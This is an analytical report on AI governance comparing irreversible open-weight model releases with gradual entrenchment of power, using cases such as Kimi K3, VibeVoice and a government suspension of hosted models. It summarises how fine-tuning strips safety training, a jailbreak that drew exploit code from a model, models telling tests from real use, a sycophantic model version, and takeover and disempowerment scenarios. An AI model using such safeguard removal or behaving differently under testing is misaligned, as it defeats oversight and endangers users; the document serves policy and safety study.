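# Releasing AI models and entrenching control over AI: visible and gradual points of no return

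## What is a point of no return, and why does it matter whether anyone can see it?

People who study how to govern advanced AI worry about two mistakes that may be permanent. In one, a dangerous AI model spreads to people who will misuse it, and nobody can get it back. In the other, a small group gains control over AI, uses it to gain control over much else, and becomes too strong for anyone to remove. Limiting powerful models to a few groups guards against the first mistake but is also one way control could concentrate, so the two worries tend to come up in the same arguments.

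### The two errors

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers decide how much access outsiders get, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options. At one end, no outsider can use the model. In between, people can use it through a chat application or an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. At the other end, anyone can download the weights, training data and code for free.

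Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while a hosted model stays on its provider's servers. This difference determines who can correct a mistake. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, send a fix to every user at once, or block a user. A developer that has published weights can release a better version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Users of hosted models, however, depend on the provider. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes that providers can also hide flaws from public scrutiny, raise prices and withdraw access.

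Proliferation is the spread of a capable AI model, or of the means to build one, to actors whom nobody can force to give it up. The most direct route is an open-weight release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). From then on, anyone with enough storage could keep a copy. This example shows how proliferation happens and does not imply that the release was a mistake. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release to research and to users with little money may outweigh the added risk.

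Concentration of power through AI is a shift of control over important decisions to a small group, which may be a company, a government or a faction inside either. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs in their working software. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company, and argues for open-weight models, so the figure comes from an interested party. Even if the figure is right, this market share does not yet give the providers a worrying kind of power, because customers can switch. But if customers rebuild their software around one provider and let go the staff who used to do the work, leaving becomes more expensive each year, even though no contract forbids it. If the providers also spend part of their income on lobbying against rules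 that would make leaving easier, they have begun to entrench themselves.

Entrenchment, the process by which those who hold power make it harder to remove or constrain them, is older than AI. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when an elected government weakens democratic institutions, usually gradually and by legal means. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) predict that concentration in AI will be nearly impossible to reverse once it has set in. They base this forecast on a feedback loop rather than on observation: data improve models, better models attract users, and users supply more data.

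### When an outcome can no longer be undone

The phrase "point of no return" comes from air navigation, where it means the place on a flight beyond which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to get back to the airfield it left. Nothing happens when the aircraft passes that point, so the crew knows where it is only if someone has calculated it. A change of wind moves it.

In AI governance, a point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo an outcome by means they would be willing to use. Some outcomes, such as human extinction, are physically impossible to undo. Others could be undone, but nobody able to do it would accept the consequences. A government could in principle try to eliminate every copy of a published model by searching every computer within its borders and going to war for access to the rest, but none would. Similarly, a large enough uprising could remove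 an entrenched ruler, but the deaths involved may deter everyone who might begin one. Both errors at issue are irreversible mainly in this second sense, so the definition has to cover unwillingness as well as physical impossibility.

Let C(t) be the effort and resources needed to undo the outcome at time t, and let B(t) be the most that anyone able to act at that time would commit to undoing it. The point of no return is the earliest moment after which C stays above B. A temporary gap isn't enough, because B can recover. For example, a public that shrugs at a monopoly this year may turn on it after a scandal. Publishing weights mostly affects C, which jumps as copies multiply. Entrenchment can raise C too, but it also lowers B by stripping people of their capacity to reverse, meaning the votes, courts, money, information and access they would need to undo a step, even if they are as willing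 as ever to do so. Nobody can measure either quantity precisely, so the notation only identifies which factors to examine.

The point of no return can therefore come long before the event people fear. Kokotajlo (2020) made this argument about AI systems seizing power from humans in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He wrote that planners should focus on the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which may come years before any AI rules anything. In one of his scenarios, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow them down. At that stage it may already be too late to prevent a takeover, even though none has happened.

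Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly advises focusing on the time when you can still act rather than the time when the catastrophe occurs. Kokotajlo adds at the end that influence might decline over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the decline may have already begun. This possibility deserves more attention than he gives it. If influence declines slowly, different people and institutions reach the point of no return at different times. A single customer may lose the power to resist early on and a national parliament much later, so speaking of "the date" is a simplification. The timing also depends on the means available to them, as it does for the pilot with a reserve tank.

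Warning time is the interval between the first usable sign of an error and its point of no return. A sign is usable only if it reaches someone who could act on it.

### A dated event and an undated process

The two errors seem to differ sharply in what anyone can observe, because a release has a date and an author, while entrenchment may have neither. If this contrast holds, institutions should find it easier to watch for dangerous releases than for gradual entrenchment, and a policy that addresses only visible dangers would neglect entrenchment.

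| | Releasing a dangerous model | Entrenching control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A developer publishes weights, and others copy them | A small group gains control over important decisions, perhaps in many steps, and makes itself harder to remove |
| What can be seen | An upload by a named developer on a known day; rarely where the copies go | Single contracts, laws and appointments; rarely what they add up to |
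| Who would have to act | Beforehand, the developer or a government with authority over it; afterwards, everyone who holds a copy | Customers, regulators, courts, legislators and voters, some of whom the process itself weakens |
| What repair would take | Deleting every copy, or building defences against whatever the model makes possible | A coalition strong enough to take power back from those who hold it |

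The table exaggerates the contrast between release and gradual entrenchment because it compares a typical case of each. Weights can also leave a company without any announcement, for example through theft. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights, but that current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that none had occurred or that the thieves had avoided detection.

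### What "detectable" can mean

Calling an error detectable may mean that people can see the event at all, that they can see it coming, or that they can recognise it as an error. An error can be detectable in one of these senses but not another, as Kimi K3 shows.

Everyone who cared to look could see the event. Moonshot published the weights on a day that newspapers could print.

It is less clear whether anyone could usefully have seen it beforehand. Eleven days passed between the model's launch and the publication of its weights, but that gave warning only to someone who expected the weights to follow and could stop a company in Beijing from publishing them. A process that takes ten years to entrench a group in power should allow far more time for a response than a file transfer does, provided that somebody interprets the early steps correctly.

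People who all saw the release of Kimi K3 still disagree about whether it was an error. News Anyway reports that some US officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models after the release, while investors and founders warned that restrictions would hurt American competitiveness; by early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter in favour of open weights. Evidence that might settle the dispute is hard to get. One method is to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, but Bengio and colleagues call such estimates complex and dependent on context.

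Steps towards concentrated power are also hard to recognise. A company that buys the best available model from the largest provider is making a sensible purchase, and so is the next company. Grey and Segerie similarly describe people handing tasks over to AI through a series of decisions, each of which looks rational by itself. To see the purchases as parts of something harmful, an observer needs a past baseline to compare with the present and some view of how much dependence is too much. Those who gain from the process have an incentive to describe each step as routine.

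All three questions apply to both releases and entrenchment, and a reassuring answer to one offers little reassurance about the others. A regulator who learns of a dangerous release only from the news has detected it, but too late to prevent it. A parliament may watch a fully documented takeover of its own powers for years and mistake it for ordinary politics.

### Decisive and accumulative risks

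The closest thing to a general framework for this contrast comes from philosophy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides risks of human extinction or irrecoverable decline by how they come about. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event with such a result. Her standard example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that together weaken society, until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse.

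Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. By then, AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have each done damage that society could absorb. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause market crashes, which lead to riots and then to wars among states that can no longer coordinate a response.

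In Kasirzadeh's account, decisive disruption starts from a single superintelligent system, reaches everything quickly and accelerates at once, while accumulative disruption starts from many AI systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions and adds up over time. None of these differences concerns whether institutions can detect the risk. In the 2040 scenario, the layoffs and the surveillance are in plain view, but people miss their combined effect. Part of a decisive failure may also stay hidden. Grey and Segerie, who apply the distinction to risks that arise from AI's place in larger social systems, say that decisive failures have an identifiable trigger but that the underlying vulnerability builds up before it.

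The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks therefore doesn't match the distinction between releases and entrenchment. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario includes both private laboratories that use widely available AI to make more dangerous pathogens, which is a consequence of proliferation, and a handful of conglomerates that hold most AI capability. Entrenchment fits her definition of accumulative risk only in part, because it doesn't have to end in collapse. A regime that nobody can remove might run smoothly for a very long time. Grey and Segerie's account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, also allows for a practically irreversible loss without any single catastrophe.

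Kasirzadeh discusses detection in reply to the objection that tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be impractical or impossible. She argues that attention to how the disruptions interact makes better-aimed monitoring possible. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, somewhat as financial regulators follow risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she prefers central oversight modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. This is a reasonable division of labour, but she does not establish that the monitors could do what it requires. She lists early-warning signals among the open problems and leaves it to other work to find the critical thresholds. Until someone locates these thresholds, nobody can build a tripwire, meaning a measurable threshold, fixed in advance, whose crossing obliges a named body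 to act.

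## When does the release of a model's weights become irreversible?

To publish a model's weights, a developer uploads the files to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, usually with a licence and a description. Until someone else downloads the files, the developer can undo the release by deleting the page. Once someone has downloaded them, a recall works only if everyone who holds a copy agrees to delete it.

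Getting every copy deleted is unlikely once there are many holders, even if they are cooperative. If each of n holders independently deletes the files on request with probability p, all of them do so with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, a recall from 100 holders succeeds about 37% of the time, and a recall from 1,000 holders about once in 23,000 attempts. People who want a model for something harmful will be far less likely to delete it. One surviving copy can replace all the others, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

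A developer therefore can no longer recall a model's weights once one person who would refuse to delete them has downloaded them. Nobody can tell when this happens, because that download looks like any other. For a popular model, it probably happens within hours of release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, or about 4,000 an hour, although one user can account for many of them.

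### Why deleting the original page does not help

In 2025, Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model it had published on 25 August. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced on the project's GitHub page that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The large version of the model also disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page. But according to *vibevoice-models*, a mirror (a page offering copies of someone else's files), another user had uploaded a copy on 4 September, at about the time Microsoft took the original down. The mirror also offers a smaller VibeVoice model that Microsoft first published in December, so the withdrawn weights were still available at least three months later.

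Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from a hosting platform a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not bother to look elsewhere. But motivated people, whom a recall most needs to reach, can still find a copy that someone has uploaded elsewhere or kept on a private disk. Deleting the model's page also removes the obvious place to post a warning or a corrected version.

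Meanwhile, many users quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Storing the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at four bits each instead of 16 shrinks them from 200 gigabytes to 50, usually with some loss of quality. Quantizing also produces a different file, so a platform that searches for exact copies of the original will miss it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how people can then merge the model with others, connect it to software tools, and upload the result, which others can modify in turn. Public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share descend from a fairly small number of base releases. After several rounds of changes, it may be hard to tell who made a version or which safeguards it still has.

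### How users remove the safeguards

Developers protect models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by surrounding them with filters that check their inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off the filters.

Removing the refusals takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to train models to resist such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed these protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. People do this outside laboratories too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image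 models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that these protections are so weak because fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the ability back. The paper's alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the data the model first learns from, so that there is less to bring back. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did.

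Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They also point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering difficult. A developer has to filter before release because it can't repair the copies people already have.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights misses the real problem, because customers can also strip safeguards from hosted models whenever providers let them fine-tune. Researchers have demonstrated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model. The objection is correct about this weakness, but it overlooks how hosted and released models differ in what anyone can do afterwards. As Toh and Jain point out, a provider that notices a customer stripping out safeguards can cancel that customer's access,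 though it may fail to notice.

### What a provider of a hosted model can still do

Toh and Jain list the controls that a developer keeps while a model stays on its servers, and Zhang (2026) gives a similar list in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
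|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can examine requests and answers for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The provider can cap how much each customer uses the model | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Updates | A change to the model or its filters reaches every user at once | The holder decides whether to install it |
| Revoking access | The provider can block a person or an organisation | The holder needs nobody's permission |
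| Shutdown | The provider can switch the model off for everyone | The copy keeps working |

In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outside evaluators found that a new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not roll back.

After release, some control remains over people who use a model without downloading it. The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own, so many users rent access from a cloud company that runs a copy. That company can monitor its customers and cut them off, and a government could order it to do so. These measures would affect ordinary users, but not a group that runs the model on its own machines.

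### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and three days later the US government forced it to withdraw them. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

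Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, a kind of rule that normally limits what companies may send abroad. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the Commerce Department imposed it in a private letter requiring Anthropic to get US permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

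The order did not bar American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they now need controls to identify their users.

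A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, had alarmed the government. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon as the source. Anthropic says Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work, that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the incident.

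On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in return for the lifting of controls, the company promised to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity.

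The government could act on a disputed warning because the action was reversible. The suspension stopped further use while Anthropic changed the safeguards, and if the government was wrong about the danger, customers lost 19 days of access needlessly. But the shutdown could not take back anything the models had already written, so anyone who had obtained working attack code between 9 and 12 June would still have had it.

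If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter could have made it take down the download page, but foreigners who already had the files could have kept using them. The disputed capability may have been available to them anyway. One of the models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which generally publishes its models' weights, and an order to Anthropic could not stop people from using copies of that model.

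### Why the danger may appear only after release

A jailbreak surfaced within three days of Fable 5's release, but a model's dangers can take much longer to appear because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. Let K(W, t) be the most that anyone can do with a fixed set of weights W using the methods known at time t. The weights don't change and people rarely forget a useful method, so K can rise over time but hardly ever falls. Tests before release give a lower bound on K at the time of testing, since testers may miss the best method then available. The danger of an open-weight model depends on how high K gets over the years in which copies remain in use.

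The clearest recent gains have come from longer reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that over the previous year, developers improved models by letting them use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before a final answer, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Much of this evidence concerns companies improving their own models, but outsiders can apply such techniques to weights that are already public. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of about 1,000 worked examples that users can use to train an ordinary model to reason at length. Someone could now fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, on those examples. No test at the time of the model's release could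 have covered that option.

Tools can raise a model's risk without any change to its weights. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 3 it works for extended periods and has authority to act in the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. A user who writes software around a published model may move it up this scale, even if the developer tested it only as a chatbot. The scale is a conceptual proposal that explains how a model's risk could grow, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

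Fine-tuning can bring out abilities as well as remove refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which models that had seemed relatively safe when they came from the developer showed harmful capabilities after their weights were modified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for testing open-weight models after fine-tuning them as a malicious user might. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried in 2025.

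Testing has become harder in another way. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

If someone discovers a dangerous use a year after a model's weights are published, the warning comes after the point of no return. If the model were hosted instead, its provider could still use every measure in the table. Such late gains can occur, but their size is much less certain, because most of the evidence shows that particular techniques work and does not track one published model over several years. A released model may also matter less over time as better models and defences appear, even though its copies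 remain.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers postpone the irreversible step through staged deployment, by first giving outsiders partial access, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights later if they are satisfied. A longer hosted stage lets outsiders try more methods while the developer can still respond. But users who need the weights to work with private data or do their own research have to wait, and staging cannot test methods invented after the weights are released.

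## Do institutions learn of a release in time to stop it?

People outside a developer usually learn that it has published a model's weights on the day it does so, when recalling them may already be impossible. To prevent the release, a warning has to come earlier, from people inside the developer or from tests of the model, and reach someone with the power to withhold the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are contrasting examples.

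### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would postpone the release because it needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He added that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the two models on 5 August.

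*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model for harmful tasks themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with web access, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

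They then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields, the level at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Since the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, they concluded that it was below "High" too. This result is more reassuring if o3 was far below the threshold. The gap between the two models could be small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models in that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

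OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This argument is reasonable for one release, but if every developer relies on it, a series of models can each add a little danger and still pass the test, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

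OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached "High", even after fine-tuning with the company's advanced training tools. METR and SecureBio, which assess risks from AI, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method as outsiders before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. They commented on a draft and on details of the tests but did not fine-tune the model themselves, and the decision to publish remained OpenAI's.

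In this case the warning system worked about as well as a voluntary one can. Altman had authority over the weights and delayed the release to get more evidence. But the public knew about the delay only because he announced it, and nobody outside OpenAI could have overruled him if the results had been worse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that no enforceable US framework specifically governed open-weight models at the time. It also contrasts companies' safety practices and notes that Meta had recently published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

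### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Outsiders knew well in advance when Kimi K3's weights were due. When Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. Hugging Face, which would host the files, had a countdown on its *Kimi-K3* page (2026). Outsiders knew much less about the model itself. On launch day, Moonshot had not published a repository or model card, or confirmed a licence, so developers could try the hosted model but not inspect it independently (Tinycore Studios, 2026).

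Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together and published some results on 23 July, four days before the deadline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks are based on recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.AI and the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June, scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

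The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI infer that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

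These results are reassuring only in comparison with the best hosted models, which were well ahead of Kimi K3. It was about to become the most capable open-weight model on these tests, and anyone would be able to keep it. The evidence was also thin, because the tests covered only cyber capabilities and Moonshot's hosting setup limited the testers to some of their usual tasks. UK AISI planned to repeat its more thorough tests on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them.

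Even a much more alarming result would not have let either institute stop the release. Moonshot could have cancelled it, and Chinese officials could presumably have forced Moonshot to do so. The US government might have pressed Hugging Face, an American company, not to host the files, but Moonshot could have used a platform in China. The US government's main tool, export controls on the chips that developers need for training, applies earlier. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If he was right, the export controls had already failed to keep those chips from Moonshot.

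Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot published the weights on schedule, along with a detailed technical report. The people best placed to judge the model's danger had expected the release but had no authority over it.

### How closed models give warning of open ones

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, can also provide warning without the cooperation of the developer planning an open release. The most capable models have so far usually been closed, and open-weight models have caught up some months later. When a closed model shows a new and dangerous ability, governments and companies can expect an open-weight model to have it before long. They may be unable to stop that release, but they can use the interval to repair software, train staff or build other defences.

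The warning defenders can expect is the lag between a closed model's release and an open-weight equivalent, minus the time testers need to establish what the closed model can do. If the lag is four months and testing takes one, defenders have three months, which is too short if repairs take six. Early access can lengthen the warning. In April 2026, Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model after warning that it was good at finding software vulnerabilities, so selected defenders could start work before other customers had the model.

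Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. It estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

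UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only cyber capabilities and puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, based mainly on GLM-5.2. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from novice level to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The upper figure comes from a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

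| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Combined score across many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, models from 2025 | Cyber tasks, internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, models from 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks only | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns GLM-5.3, a later Z.AI model. The estimates do not clearly show whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month, and its cyber estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. The estimates are based on different tasks and models, so small differences between them may mean little.

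Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers know what is in the tests and can tune models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's index had the same bias, the four-month gap it shows would really be nearly eight months. But the comparison may overstate the gap, because private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. UK AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

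The main difficulty is that past lags, however carefully measured, do not establish when the next capability will arrive. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months would have open-weight models matching them between August and November, but the institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The estimate also depends on a closed model coming first. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, the lag for that model would be zero.

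When an open-weight equivalent arrives, it may be cheaper to use as well as harder to control. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though V4-Pro did not get as far. If defenders wait for evidence that attackers are using a capability, many more attackers may be able to afford it by then.

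### Who has the power to stop a release?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary US system for reviewing advanced models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause under which this must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

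In August, news organisations reported that the White House had exempted Chinese open-weight models from the resulting framework. No public document confirms this. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* relied on anonymous sources, and the White House had no immediate comment.

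The reports agree on the substance, but the exemption appears to be broader than the headlines suggest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also cites unnamed sources, describes a framework that covers only the most advanced closed models and exempts open models from any country. Most leading Chinese models are exempt because they are open. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they might still extend the framework to open-weight models. The framework is voluntary, so the exemption did not free Moonshot from any duty. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the system depends on companies wanting the government's favor, which China does not care about.

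The US government does have binding powers, and in June it used an export control against Anthropic's hosted models. It is unclear whether such an order could lawfully stop an American developer from publishing weights, and it would not bind a Chinese developer working in China. Federal policy has also changed direction repeatedly. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of advanced models to report to the government. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights at that stage and proposed that the government watch for evidence that would justify restrictions. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Zhang observes that governments have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have not created a clear mechanism for deciding when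 to use them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but disclosure does not give officials a veto over a release.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks, even if they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer does not need a licence before publishing, and a recall comes too late for copies people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues describe how the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, addresses this problem by emphasising safeguards and documentation before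 release.

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Özcan and colleagues, writing in July 2025, found that the rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected capabilities. It is also unclear how far rules for services cover a company that only uploads weights. In practice, Chinese officials could probably stop a company based in China without a specific rule.

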